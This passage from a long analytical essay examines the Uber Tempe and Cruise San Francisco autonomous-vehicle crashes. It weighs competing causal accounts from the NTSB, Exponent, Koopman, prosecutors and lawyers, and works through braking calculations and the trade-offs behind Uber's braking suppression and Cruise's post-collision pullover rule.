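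Exponent declined to assign a single root cause to the whole incident. It named the mistaken finding of a side impact as the root cause of the second movement and called the map error a contributing factor. This ranking is less clear-cut than it sounds because, by Exponent's own description, the side-impact label made the car select the pullover maneuver, and the map error made it move to complete that maneuver. With a correct map, the car would apparently have found that it was already in an acceptable place, even with the wrong label, and would have stayed on top of the pedestrian without dragging her.

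Koopman gives the map less weight. He argues that maps of city streets will always contain errors, so a car that has just hit something has to be safe even when its map is wrong. The defect description in NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the summary with which the agency closed its investigation, mentions the pedestrian's position but not the map. It quotes Cruise's statement that the collision detection software could make the car pull over "instead of remaining stationary". Cruise told the agency that its updated software would have kept the car stationary.

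### The second movement

After the impact, the car slowed at an average of 0.44 g, came to its first stop with its bumper just ahead of the Nissan's, and set off again a twentieth of a second later. The stop was so brief that it appears to have been the end of the braking that began before the impact, rather than a pause in which the system assessed the situation and chose to move. The post-collision response, which was to find a place to pull over, began as soon as that braking ended.

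The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to the car's left-side wide-angle camera from the moment of the collision until the car's final stop. The ADS briefly detected her legs while she was under the car, but it neither classified nor tracked them. Koopman attributes this to the software not having been trained on pictures of legs sticking out from under a car. That is plausible, but Exponent's public text neither confirms it nor rules it out.

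The anti-lock brakes had also activated when the left front wheel ran over her. A few hours later, Wood reviewed data from the remote assistance center and noticed that the picture from the car moved up and down. A human driver would have felt those bumps. The car's brakes and wheels reacted to them separately, and Exponent's account describes no part of the system that combined those reactions with the lost pedestrian track to infer that a person was under the car.

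Her body eventually stopped the car in another way. By 3.4 seconds after impact, a camera showed her leg around the left rear wheel. At 3.8 seconds, traction control intervened because she was, in Exponent's words, "physically resisting the motion of the vehicle". Koopman reads the graphs as showing the left front wheel spinning at perhaps 20 mph around then, far faster than the car was moving.

Meanwhile, the left rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the other three. Two seconds after the traction control event, the accumulated difference was large enough to put the car into a degraded state, Cruise's term for a condition in which the system has recorded a failure and limits what the car may do. According to Quinn Emanuel's timeline, the diagnostics attributed the mismatch to a failed wheel speed sensor. That report ended the dragging, but it was wrong. No component had broken,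 and the sensor was accurately measuring a wheel that was spinning on a woman's leg.

Exponent writes that the degraded state made the car "initiate an immediate stop". Koopman disputes the word "immediate", and the figures support him. After the impact, the car stopped from 18.6 mph in 1.78 seconds. Its second stop took three seconds from a speed of at most 7.7 mph. The speed was probably lower than that, because the car covered 20 feet in seven seconds, an average of about 2 mph.

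Cruise's scheme for degraded states may explain the delay. It ranked the states from one to five according to how much driving ability the car had left. In the first, the car could finish its shift before going in for service. In the third, it pulled over to the side of the road. In the fourth, it slowed gradually while steering toward a safe place. It stopped quickly in its lane only in the fifth. Koopman describes what the car did with the phrase "gradually slowing to a stop", which comes from the description of the fourth state. If he has identified the state correctly, the scheme did not yet require the car to stop as fast as it could.

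The car came to rest with its left rear tire on the pedestrian's legs. The pullover could have gone on for much longer, because Cruise had programmed its cars to keep searching for a suitable spot for as much as 100 feet, or a whole block. According to Quinn Emanuel, Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, told a meeting of senior leaders the following afternoon that it was good the car had stopped after 20 feet when it detected interference with its tire.

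## Four accounts of what caused the harm

People who have studied these crashes mostly work from the same timelines but disagree about what to blame. Some blame a person, such as the operator in Tempe or the Nissan's driver in San Francisco. Others blame the cars' perception, the driving behavior that engineers specified, or how the companies managed safety. Most hold more than one of these views. Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because crash investigators and prosecutors mean different things by "cause."

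### A person caused it

In its probable cause statement on Tempe, the NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". Video from a camera facing the operator showed that she looked down toward the bottom of the center console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads, including 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the first lap, on the same section of North Mill Avenue where the crash later happened.

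The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or at least hit her less hard. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, told police that the pedestrian "came out of nowhere", according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The dashboard video seems to support Vasquez's account, since the pedestrian isn't visible in it until about two seconds before impact, but NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found visibility to be considerably better than the video suggests.

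The pedestrian's conduct is also part of the explanation. The NTSB found that she broke Arizona law by crossing where she did, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgment. Signs on the median directed people to the crosswalk 380 feet to the north, but the median also had a decorative brick path that looked like a walkway. The city replaced the path with rocks after the crash.

Prosecutors considered charging both Uber and Vasquez. The Maricopa County Attorney's Office sent the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest, because it had previously worked with Uber. According to the law firm Jones Day (2019), that work was a public safety campaign. Yavapai's county attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), replied in March 2019, without giving reasons, that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Her letter predates the NTSB's report by eight months,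 so the report cannot explain her decision. Fox News later reported, incorrectly, that prosecutors declined to charge Uber after the NTSB had identified Vasquez's inattention as the primary cause.

Clearing Uber removed the conflict of interest, so Polk returned the case to Maricopa County. Prosecutors there charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on August 27, 2020, and she pleaded not guilty, as CKOM reported. The county attorney, Allister Adel, presented it as a case of distracted driving. KTAR's *Woman indicted in Tempe self-driving Uber accident that killed pedestrian* quotes Adel's sentence about drivers' duties, which begins "When a driver gets behind the wheel of a car".

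Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, argued in *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause* that the grand jury should have compared her with another person monitoring an automated vehicle, not with someone driving an ordinary car. That is a fair point, though it might not have helped her much. Uber required its operators to watch the road and be ready to take over, which makes it hard to accept the lawyers' claim that she was "doing exactly what her employer had instructed her to do". But the NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", so many people in her position might also have looked away.

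The lawyers also denied that she had been watching the show. According to Fox News, they said she was looking at Uber's staff messaging app while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. She had instead told the NTSB that she was using the tablet on which operators reported events, but the tablet recorded no input from her in the last 19 minutes.

Neither version was tested at trial, because Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment on July 28, 2023. Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) placed her on supervised probation for three years. The offense was "undesignated", so the court could later classify it as a felony or a misdemeanor. Endangerment means exposing someone to danger, so the conviction does not establish that she caused the death.

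The Cruise car in San Francisco had no operator, so this account blames the Nissan's driver instead. Quinn Emanuel made this argument in a report that Cruise filed with the CPUC in January 2024. Koopman quotes the report's statement that "But for the human driver of the Nissan hitting the pedestrian", the accident "would not have occurred". The Cruise car did nothing to put the pedestrian in its lane, and Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Cruise staff described the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a collision as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical".

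Koopman accepts the sentence as "narrowly true". But he objects that robotaxis will keep meeting emergencies that other people start, and must respond reasonably to nearly all of them. For instance, if the woman had seen the Nissan coming, she might have run back toward the sidewalk, across the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car could then have hit her without the Nissan touching her.

The sentence also covers the 20 feet of dragging, because Quinn Emanuel uses "Accident" for the whole sequence. Without the Nissan, the woman would not have been under the car, so in that sense the Nissan's driver caused everything that followed. But this doesn't explain why a car that had stopped on top of her started driving again. Quinn Emanuel did not treat the Nissan as a full excuse, and criticized Cruise's leaders for a "myopic focus" on it.

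### Perception failed

Neither ADS correctly perceived the person in time. Uber's never recognized that a pedestrian was crossing, and Cruise's lost track of the woman and then misjudged where she was.

Someone who blames perception can argue that both companies' rules would have worked well enough with correct information. Uber's car was about 350 feet away when its radar first detected the woman. Stopping from 44 mph in that distance takes about 1.8 m/s² of braking, roughly a quarter of what the software allowed, so the emergency rules would not have applied if the software had made an early and correct prediction. If Cruise's car had registered a frontal impact, it would have stayed where it was. On this view, the engineers needed better classifiers and tracking but did not need to change the rules.

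Exponent comes closest to this position on San Francisco, since it named the mistaken finding of a side impact as the root cause of the second movement. The NTSB also listed the Uber system's inability to classify the pedestrian and predict her path among its findings, but treated this as an example of a limitation that Uber should have managed. It reasoned that a developmental ADS has "expectations of failure", so the danger depends on the safeguards around it. This is a serious objection to treating perception as the whole explanation, because if Uber expected its software to misread people sometimes, it needed a design that would still protect them when that happened.

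Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing the standard by which it judges the Cruise car. By his account, Exponent treats the car as a highly proficient robot when it speeds up toward a pedestrian in a crosswalk, predicting that she will be gone in time. When the car loses track of her a few seconds later, Exponent treats it as an immature robot that nobody could expect to handle anything so unusual. When it brakes late, Exponent compares it with a human driver, who could not have reacted fast enough either. Koopman points out that the industry usually bases its safety claims on superior sensors and superhuman reaction times, which makes it hard for a company relying on those claims to use the difficulty of tracking people as a defense.

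### The designed behavior was harmful

Both cars did harm while following rules that people had written for them. The NTSB, the main authority on the Tempe crash, found that Uber's ban on emergency braking in unavoidable crashes and the loss of Volvo's automatic emergency braking both made testing on public roads riskier. Kratter and Morrison more bluntly described the automated driving system as a program that "prioritized passenger comfort over the public's safety". They were writing as advocates and left out Uber's stated worry about false alarms, though a smooth ride was one of the engineers' goals.

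For San Francisco, NHTSA has a defect on record, the unwanted pullover for which Cruise recalled its software. Even if the Nissan's driver was entirely to blame for the first collision, the Cruise software can still have had that defect.

The recall concerned a wrong response to some collisions, but Koopman doubts that the car should choose its own response so quickly after any collision. Cruise's software treated whatever it had hit as a possible person, and he argues that it is a poor approach to safety if the vehicle then "all on its own decides to move." He would have the car wait briefly for remote assistance after any detected collision, and not move at all until the position of every vulnerable road user is known, including anyone who might be under the car.

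The case against the design is stronger for the San Francisco crash. Uber's rule withheld braking from a car that was already heading toward the pedestrian, so how much harm the rule caused depends on how much braking could have helped in the last 1.2 seconds. Cruise's car had stopped, and it would not have dragged the San Francisco pedestrian if its software had then done nothing.

### The company managed safety badly

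The NTSB called Uber's safety culture inadequate because the Advanced Technologies Group lacked staff with a background in safety management and had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The group also rarely reviewed the videos of operators at work, though it could have.

Vasquez's record suggests how little Uber knew about what happened in its cars. She had completed the test route 73 times with the ADS engaged, had never received a reprimand, and had earned a performance award in the last quarter of 2017. Her 26.5-second look down came more than 23 minutes before the impact, but Uber introduced real-time monitoring of operators' attention only after the crash.

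The NTSB concluded that Uber's safety culture "created conditions" that contributed to the operator's distraction. Kratter and Morrison overstate this as a finding that any inattention was "a direct consequence of Uber's negligence", which is a legal judgment the NTSB does not make. They also say that her conduct "barely cracked NTSB's top ten concerns", because it comes ninth and tenth in the list of findings. But the list is not in order of importance, since it opens with findings that licensing, fatigue and mechanical condition were not factors and that the emergency response was adequate. The lawyers' better argument is that but for "Uber's many and varied failures", the pedestrian would probably still be alive.

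Koopman similarly argues that Cruise removed the safety drivers from its cars too early, despite ample warning from incidents in which the cars had got in the way of emergency responders. A person in the driver's seat could have stopped the dragging and might have slowed the car before it hit anyone.

He also criticizes what Cruise did after the crash:

- He found no sign that Cruise or its contractors contacted the city's emergency dispatchers. A bystander called 911.
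- The remote assistance staff knew that someone was hurt, but Cruise's incident response team at first rated the collision as minor.
- Cruise had a playbook for responding to incidents, and its staff did not follow it because it was "too manually intensive".
- The company kept the rest of its fleet on the road.

These failures reveal a lot about the organization, and they could have affected how soon the woman got help or whether another car hurt someone else. They can't have caused the dragging, because it ended 8.8 seconds after the impact. If bad management caused her injuries from the dragging, it did so through earlier decisions, chiefly to remove the driver and to approve the pullover maneuver.

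### Cause, contribution and fault

Quinn Emanuel used the phrase "but for" to direct responsibility away from Cruise, while Vasquez's lawyers used it to direct responsibility toward Uber. The phrase identifies a necessary condition, without which the harm would not have happened, and every crash has many. The dragging in San Francisco required the Nissan's collision, the mistaken finding of a side impact, the rule that answered a side impact with a pullover, and apparently the map error. If any one of these had been absent, the car would probably have stayed where it was, or the woman would not have been under it. Proving that the Nissan's collision was necessary therefore does not rule out the other conditions as causes.

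A contributing factor makes the harm more likely or more severe, even if nobody can show that the harm would not have happened without it. Uber's poor supervision is an example. If the company had reviewed its videos, it might have caught Vasquez using her phone weeks earlier, or she might have behaved for a while and picked it up again in March.

Legal fault also requires someone to have fallen short of a legal standard. To convict Vasquez of negligent homicide, prosecutors would have had to show a "gross deviation" from the care a reasonable person would have taken. Polk found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but Uber's braking rules could still have contributed to the death. The NTSB's "probable cause" is unrelated to the probable cause that prosecutors need for an indictment, and Kratter and Morrison rightly call it a false equivalency to treat them as the same.

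The table shows what each party named and what kind of claim it was making.

| Party | Crash | What it named | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Tempe | The operator's inattention; also Uber's safety management, the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight | Probable cause and contributing factors, without fault |
| Polk | Tempe | No basis for charging Uber | Legal fault |
| Maricopa County prosecutors | Tempe | The operator | Legal fault |
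| Kratter and Morrison | Tempe | Uber's design and management, and Arizona's leniency | Necessary condition, offered as a defense against legal fault |
| Quinn Emanuel | San Francisco | The Nissan's driver | Necessary condition |
| Exponent | San Francisco | The mistaken side impact; also the map error and the failure to anticipate the woman's return to the lane | Root cause of the second movement, and contributing factors |
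| NHTSA | San Francisco | The software's response to certain collisions | Safety defect, whoever was at fault |
| Koopman | San Francisco | Perception, the pullover design and Cruise's operations | Contributing factors and lessons for engineers |

Most of these claims can be true together. In Tempe, Vasquez could have prevented the death by watching the road, the software could have prevented it by predicting the pedestrian's path, and Uber could have made both failures less dangerous. The claims conflict only when someone says that one of them is the whole explanation. Vasquez can't have been following her instructions exactly if they told her to watch the road. The Nissan driver's guilt also doesn't mean that the Cruise car responded as well as could be expected.

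### Where the accounts part

Three disagreements remain even when everyone is clear about what they mean by "cause".

People who blame perception think a correct label in Tempe, or a correct location in San Francisco, would have prevented the harm. Those who blame the rules reply that the same rules would still have been in place at the next perception error. Uber and Volvo ran simulations relevant to this disagreement, and Exponent calculated when the Cruise car would have had to brake.

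The crashes alone don't show whether the rules were reasonable when the companies chose them, because a sensible rule can still lead to an injury and a reckless one can go years without causing any. Uber was worried about cars braking hard for hazards that did not exist. Koopman suspects that Cruise was reacting to public anger over stranded robotaxis blocking the streets.

One account attributes the harm more to missing safeguards than to the driving rules themselves. The NTSB judged Uber's software mainly by the safeguards Uber had put around it. By that standard, a second operator or an attentive one might have made even a bad braking rule tolerable for testing. Cruise had removed the driver, and its remote staff connected only after the car had begun to move, so nobody could overrule the software before the car dragged the pedestrian.

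## Whether better perception or different rules would have prevented the harm

Blaming one part of the software implies that a better version of that part would have prevented or reduced the harm. Volvo, Uber and a British research center each tested such a claim for Tempe. There is less evidence for San Francisco, mainly Exponent's calculation of when the car would have had to brake and Cruise's statement that its updated software would have stayed still. The speeds and distances for both crashes are public, so readers can use simple arithmetic to check some of these claims and fill a few gaps.

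### Volvo's emergency braking

Volvo simulated how City Safety, the factory system that switched off whenever Uber's ADS was driving, would have responded in Tempe. Its engineers started from the car's known position and speed. They used video from the car's forward cameras to create 20 versions of the pedestrian's path, varying her walking speed and crossing angle. In every version she walked in a straight line at a constant pace, and the driver did nothing.

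According to the NTSB, the simulated system identified the pedestrian as on a collision path from 50 meters (164 feet) away. It warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began to brake at 1.4 seconds. In 17 of the 20 versions of the simulation, the car missed her because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its path. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

The simulation's main weakness is that Volvo assumed ideal sensors. It therefore shows what City Safety would have done after recognizing her, the step at which Uber's software failed. At 44 mph a car covers 50 meters in about 2.5 seconds, so the simulated warning must have come almost as soon as she was in range. A real camera at night might have needed longer. In footage from Uber's forward camera, she appears only about two seconds before impact, roughly half a second too late for that warning. Volvo's camera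 may have done better or worse. The simulated braking is more plausible, because she was visible even in Uber's footage by 1.4 seconds before impact.

The results are also better than City Safety's stated limits would suggest. The car was traveling at between 43 and 44 mph when the simulated braking began, slightly above the highest speed at which the system could deal with a pedestrian. The system could reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph when braking for a pedestrian, but slowing to below 10 mph required a reduction of more than 33 mph. The NTSB doesn't comment on the difference. The result of 17 out of 20 can't be read as an 85 percent chance of survival, because Volvo chose the variations to cover a range of possible paths, not to reflect how likely each one was.

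A track test by Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom is more convincing about the sensors, because a real car had to detect a physical object. Thatcham drove a 2017 XC90 at the speed of the Tempe crash toward a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle across the road. The car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB's summary doesn't give the number of runs that ended each way, the impact speeds, or the lighting conditions. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing program, had tested a Volvo S90 sedan with the same generation of technology. When driven at up to 37 mph, about 7 mph slower than Uber's car was going, the S90 avoided an adult dummy crossing the road.

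The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, reached a similar view within five months of the crash. Claims Journal (2018) reports that David Zuby, the institute's chief research officer, said Volvo's City Safety system would have prevented or mitigated the crash, but said only that it was possible the woman would have lived. That assessment seems about right. The system would very likely have made the impact much less severe and may well have prevented it, but the evidence for prevention depends heavily on how well Volvo's sensors worked in the dark.

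### Uber's rerun of the crash

Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash on a September 2018 version of its software. The company reported that the newer software detected the woman and correctly classified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, when she was about 88 meters (290 feet) away. It predicted that she would cross into the car's path and began to brake more than four seconds before impact, which would have prevented the crash.

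The rerun can't show whether a particular fix, such as keeping an object's tracking history when its label changes, would have saved her. By September 2018 Uber had changed how the software combined sensor data, predicted paths and braked in an emergency. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* also mentions "other changes" without listing them. Any one of these might have been enough to produce the result, or it might have taken several together. To find out, Uber would have had to change one thing at a time, for example by running the new prediction rules with the old classifier. The NTSB reports no such test.

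In the rerun, the car had about 80 meters in which to stop from about 45 mph. That takes only about 2.5 m/s² of braking, well within Uber's old limits, so the changes to the emergency rules probably contributed nothing to the result. The improvement must have come from better perception, prediction or both.

Uber's engineers also knew how the car should have responded. They had worked on the software for six months after the crash, with detailed records of it, and the company itself reported the rerun's result. The rerun is decent evidence that software could have handled this pedestrian on this road with the sensors already on the car. It is weaker evidence of how the same software would have handled another unusual pedestrian.

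### Braking in the last 1.2 seconds

None of these tests covers how much braking could still have helped after the ADS recognized the danger, which is the question the emergency rules raise most directly. An idealized calculation gives a rough answer. It ignores steering and the delay before the brakes respond, and it treats the woman as standing still at the point of impact.

When the ADS detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was traveling at 43.2 mph (19.3 meters per second). Based on the speeds in the NTSB's timeline, it was about 22.3 meters (73 feet) from the point of impact.

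If Uber had removed only the one-second suppression, the ADS would have started braking at once, but the jerk limit would have let deceleration increase by only 5 m/s² each second. The car would have reached the woman after 1.23 seconds, before deceleration reached the permitted maximum of 7 m/s². By then it would have slowed by ½ × 5 × 1.23² = 3.8 m/s (8.5 mph), and it would have hit her at about 35 mph.

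If the jerk limit were 20 m/s³, the value Uber adopted after the crash, braking would reach 7 m/s² in about a third of a second and stay there, and the car would hit the pedestrian at about 23 mph. If the car could brake immediately at 0.92 g (9.0 m/s²), the average Tempe police measured for that stretch of road, it would stop in 19.3² ÷ (2 × 9.0) = 20.7 meters, about five feet short of her.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at the point of impact |
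|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Uber's limits, without the one-second suppression | About 35 mph |
| The same maximum, with the jerk limit raised to 20 m/s³ | About 23 mph |
| The same maximum, reached instantly | About 17 mph |
| 0.92 g, reached instantly | Stops about 5 feet short |

Removing Uber's one-second suppression of braking would by itself have lowered the impact speed by only about 4 mph, because the jerk limit would have used up most of the time that the ADS gained. Raising the jerk limit while keeping the suppression would have lowered it by less than 1 mph, even if the rules had let the ADS brake merely to soften an impact, because only a fifth of a second would have been left. Uber had to change both rules to make a real difference, and it did. At 23 mph a car has about a third of the energy it has at 39 mph, though nobody can know whether the woman would have survived.

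Real brakes would have done somewhat worse than this. A delay of a tenth of a second uses up more than the five feet to spare in the last row, so even with full braking a real car would probably have hit her at a low speed. But a slower car also arrives later, which gives her more time to get clear. In the 23 mph case she gains about a quarter of a second, enough to walk roughly one more foot. The damage to the Volvo was only slightly to the passenger side of center, so she and the bicycle would still have been in front of the car.

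By the same arithmetic, Uber's software had until about 2.2 seconds before impact to predict that she would cross. With both of its original limits in place, the car needed about 41 meters (136 feet) to stop from just over 44 mph, and at that moment it was that far from the point of impact. If the ADS had predicted the crossing before then, it could have stopped the car within its ordinary limits, without using the emergency rules. It had first detected her 3.4 seconds earlier. After that moment, better perception could not have stopped the car in time under Uber's rules, and the outcome depended increasingly on how soon and how hard those rules let it brake.

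In Tempe, a correct prediction would have prevented the collision without any change to the braking rules. Different braking rules would have made the collision much less severe but probably would not have prevented it, because the ADS recognized the danger so late. This partly supports those who blame perception, but "better perception" has to include the prediction rules that Uber's engineers wrote, since the sensors had detected the pedestrian in plenty of time.

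### What an attentive driver could have done in Tempe

Four days after the crash, Tempe police tested how far away a driver could have seen the woman. An officer of similar height, in similar dark clothing, stood at the edge of the road with a bicycle while another officer drove the Uber car toward the site. The driver could see the standing officer from 637 feet before the impact point. That is a high estimate, because the driver was moving at 5 mph and knew to look for someone.

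The NTSB used a more cautious starting point. The road curves under a highway just before the crash site, and drivers in a curve don't usually look beyond their own lane. So the investigators assumed that an attentive driver might not have noticed the woman until the car left the curve, 3.9 seconds before impact and 243 feet away. They calculated that the driver could still have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve.

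This estimate is probably too strict. The NTSB put the time needed to stop at 2.1 seconds and appears to have subtracted it from the time the car would have taken to reach the woman without braking. But a car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover at a steady speed in the same time. Full braking from 44 mph takes about 70 feet, which leaves 173 feet, or about 2.7 seconds, to notice the woman and react. The extra time strengthens the NTSB's conclusion that an attentive operator would likely have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

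On these figures, a person braking as hard as possible could have started as late as about 1.2 seconds before impact and still stopped, again ignoring brake delay. Uber's ADS needed to start about a second earlier because its limits made it brake more gently than a person could. A system with those limits has to be better than a human at spotting danger just to stop in the same situations, and Uber's was much worse.

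### The first impact in San Francisco

The Cruise car harmed the pedestrian twice, first by hitting and running over her and then by dragging her. The two need separate answers.

Exponent calculated that the car would have missed her if the ADS had started to brake as soon as she entered the car's lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. According to Exponent's figures, as reported by Koopman, the car was then 21.5 feet (6.55 meters) away and traveling at 18.4 mph (8.2 meters per second). Stopping in that distance requires a deceleration of 8.2² ÷ (2 × 6.55), or about 5.2 m/s², a little over half a g. If the brakes take a fifth of a second to respond, the car has 16 feet left and needs about 0.7 g.

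Those are hard stops, but a modern car can manage them on dry pavement, and the Volvo in Tempe could have braked harder than either. Exponent's claim is therefore believable, though Cruise's car would have had to brake harder than it did. After the impact, it took 1.78 seconds to stop from 18.6 mph, an average deceleration of about 0.48 g. At that rate, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 6 mph even if it had started braking 0.78 seconds before the impact.

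A bigger problem is that the calculation allows the ADS no time to detect her. If the car could brake at 0.92 g, like the Volvo, it would have had about a third of a second for everything else, including detecting her, deciding to brake and building up pressure in the brakes. The real ADS took 0.53 seconds just to send the command. To avoid her at this stage, it would have needed to be much quicker at interpreting a body that had just fallen off the roof of another car, which is a hard perception problem. Braking a little earlier would still have helped, and Exponent concedes that it might have made the impact less severe.

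Exponent also maintains that no human driver could have reacted that fast. This is surely true of a driver who does nothing until the woman lands in the lane, and it is a fair answer to the claim that the car did worse than a person would have. But it doesn't show that the collision was unavoidable. According to Koopman, Exponent accepts that at least some drivers would have braked or swerved in this type of situation, presumably in response to something earlier.

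The obvious cue to brake was the Nissan hitting the pedestrian in the next lane, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. The Cruise car was traveling at 17.6 mph and, judging by its later speeds, was about 77 feet from the point of impact. If it had begun to brake then, it could have stopped in time at only about 1.3 m/s², which is gentle enough for an ordinary red light. A human driver who took a second and a half to react would have needed about 2.7 m/s², still well short of an emergency stop. Exponent's view that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her therefore seems to assume that the driver would see a car hit a pedestrian in the next lane and not slow down. Some drivers would freeze or be looking elsewhere, but it isn't obvious that a reasonable driver would.

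The ADS had no rule to slow down when a person in the next lane is about to be hit or has just been hit. Such a rule could plausibly have prevented even the Cruise car's first impact with the woman, using the perception the car already had. The ADS had forecasts consistent with the Nissan hitting her and was still tracking her when it did, so the rule would not have required it to follow her over the Nissan's roof. The rule could also make a car brake for collisions that never happen, and nobody has published a test of how often it would do so on Cruise's software.

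### The dragging

The dragging of the pedestrian in San Francisco is the clearest case in either crash of harm that a different rule would have prevented. By the time the car first stopped, its software had detected a collision and was treating whatever it had hit as a possible person. A rule that the car must stay still after any suspected contact with a person would have applied immediately. It would have prevented the dragging even if the car had still been wrong about which side she was on, where the lane ended and what her legs were.

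News reports, including one in Carrier Management (2024), tended to blame the dragging on the car's mistakes about its own position and the woman's. Correcting the car's estimate of her position would have produced an emergency stop, but a simpler rule would have made all the mistakes harmless without better sensors or a better map. That rule would also cover a future crash in which the software makes a new mistake about where a person is.

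Such a rule still works only if the software detects the contact. In San Francisco, the car hit the woman at 18.6 mph and detected the collision. A car that nudged a person at walking pace might not detect the contact, in which case the rule would not apply.

Koopman's proposal that the car wait for remote assistance would probably have worked too, but it depends on the staff making the right decision. They could see and hear what was happening and received a three-second video of the collision, so it is hard to imagine anyone approving a pullover. But Quinn Emanuel attributes the word "minor" to these same staff, and a flat ban on moving would not depend on their judgment.

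In a statement quoted by NHTSA, Cruise said its updated software would have kept the car stationary. It is unclear from the statement whether the update corrected the software's error in locating the woman or changed what a car does after a side impact. If it only corrected that error, a different location error could trigger the same maneuver. Like Uber's rerun, the claim comes from the company and concerns a crash whose details its engineers already knew.

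The woman would have been seriously injured even if the car had stayed still after it first stopped, because its left front wheel had already run over her a quarter of a second after the impact. How much the dragging added to her injuries is uncertain. Koopman writes that the pullover "undoubtedly" led to a severe increase in them. In its suspension order, which Quinn Emanuel quotes in the report that Cruise filed, the DMV wrote more cautiously that the maneuver "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury". Neither gives a medical account that separates the injuries caused by the dragging from the earlier ones. Still, being dragged 20 feet under a car almost certainly hurt her further.

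Exponent's comparison favored a human driver only in the seconds after the impact, when Exponent expected an attentive driver to stop and investigate. Fox Business's report that the analysis "emphasized that a human driver would have performed better" is therefore too broad.

The driver in Exponent's comparison would have refused to move until somebody had looked under the car. Exponent does not claim that the driver would have known the woman was there. A person in the driver's seat can't see beneath the car and might not have located her any better than the software did. Cruise's car had also registered an impact of some sort, and its software could have followed the same rule.

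## Whether the design choices were defensible

Each company had a reason for the rule that failed. Uber held back hard braking because it feared its software would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. Cruise had its cars pull over after many collisions because a stopped robotaxi blocks the street. Both problems were real, so a fair test of each rule is how much harm the company risked to avoid that problem.

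### The reasons behind the rules

According to the NTSB, Uber introduced action suppression, a one-second pause before braking, to keep false alarms from causing extreme maneuvers. Braking at 0.7 g for a drifting plastic bag, for example, throws a car's occupants forward and risks a collision from behind.

Cruise's reasons are harder to establish. According to the version of Exponent's analysis that Cruise released, the pullover maneuver was meant to let the car reach a minimal risk condition "away from active traffic". In its recall report, Cruise describes the aim of its post-collision maneuvers as minimizing "safety risks and other disruption to the extent possible". That phrase doesn't rank safety risks against other disruption. A recall report isn't an engineering specification, so its wording can't show how Cruise's engineers weighed the two, but the pullover rule needed a clear ranking.

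Cruise was under pressure to keep streets clear. Koopman reports dozens of complaints from San Francisco's emergency responders about robotaxis that blocked roads or disrupted emergency scenes. He also cites an August 2023 Los Angeles Times story about a long line of Cruise cars stopped in San Francisco's North Beach neighborhood. NHTSA had opened an investigation in December 2022 that covered Cruise cars becoming immobilized.

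The link between this pressure and the pullover rule is only an inference. Koopman writes that Cruise "possibly" programmed the immediate pullover in response to the criticism, and the dates raise some doubt about that. Cruise's recall covers software going back to October 26, 2021, about a month after the company's driverless rides began in San Francisco and more than a year before NHTSA's investigation. If those early versions already pulled over after a side impact, the complaints of 2023 can't explain why Cruise wrote the rule, though they might explain why the company kept it.

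### When to brake for a hazard that may not exist

A simple calculation shows what Uber's engineers had to weigh. Let *p* be the probability that a hazard is real when the software raises an alarm. Let *D* be the harm that braking would avoid if the hazard is real, and *F* the harm that braking would cause if it is not. The car should brake when

*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

which is the same as saying that *p* must be greater than *F* ÷ (*D* + *F*).

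Suppose that braking for a real pedestrian avoids 100 units of harm, and that a false stop causes 2 units on average, because most false stops only shake people up but a few cause a rear-end collision. The car should then brake whenever the probability that a pedestrian is there exceeds 2 ÷ 102, or about 2 percent, so it should brake even if 49 out of 50 alarms are false. If a false stop causes 20 units of harm, perhaps because traffic is fast and close behind, the threshold rises to 20 ÷ 120, or about 17 percent.

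These numbers are invented, but almost any plausible ones give a low threshold for braking, because killing a pedestrian is so much worse than a typical false stop. Uber's worry still makes sense if its software raised a very large number of false alarms. If only one alarm in a thousand were real, braking hard for every alarm would do more harm than good under either set of numbers. Whether Uber's rule was defensible therefore depends on how often its alarms were real, and the NTSB's report doesn't give that rate.

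NHTSA analyzed 7,632 occasions on which Cruise's ADS braked hard and found that Cruise vehicles had contributed to 10 crashes, or roughly one for every 760 occasions. Four of the crashes injured a vulnerable road user. NHTSA selected the events by how hard the car braked, not by whether it should have, so this rate doesn't measure the risk of braking for a false alarm. But it suggests that hard braking usually ends without a crash and occasionally hurts someone.

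Uber was right to treat false stops as a safety problem and not merely a matter of comfort. Cruise recalled its software over the same problem in August 2024. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* lists a wrongly perceived risk ahead among the triggers for the braking and warns of rear-end collisions from "a close-following road user".

### Whether one second was worth waiting

Uber's rule delayed braking rather than forbidding it, and a delay can be worthwhile because in one second the software collects more measurements and some false alarms disappear. But because the car starts braking late, it can no longer achieve all of *D*.

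At the Tempe car's speed, Uber's limits treated a stationary hazard as an emergency only when it was about 2.2 seconds away or closer, so one second of suppression used up nearly half of the remaining time at best. In the crash, only 1.2 seconds remained when suppression began, and by the time it ended, braking could achieve almost nothing. Waiting there amounted to deciding not to brake, so it has to meet the same test as not braking. With the first set of invented numbers, waiting would have been right only if fewer than about one alarm in 50 was real.

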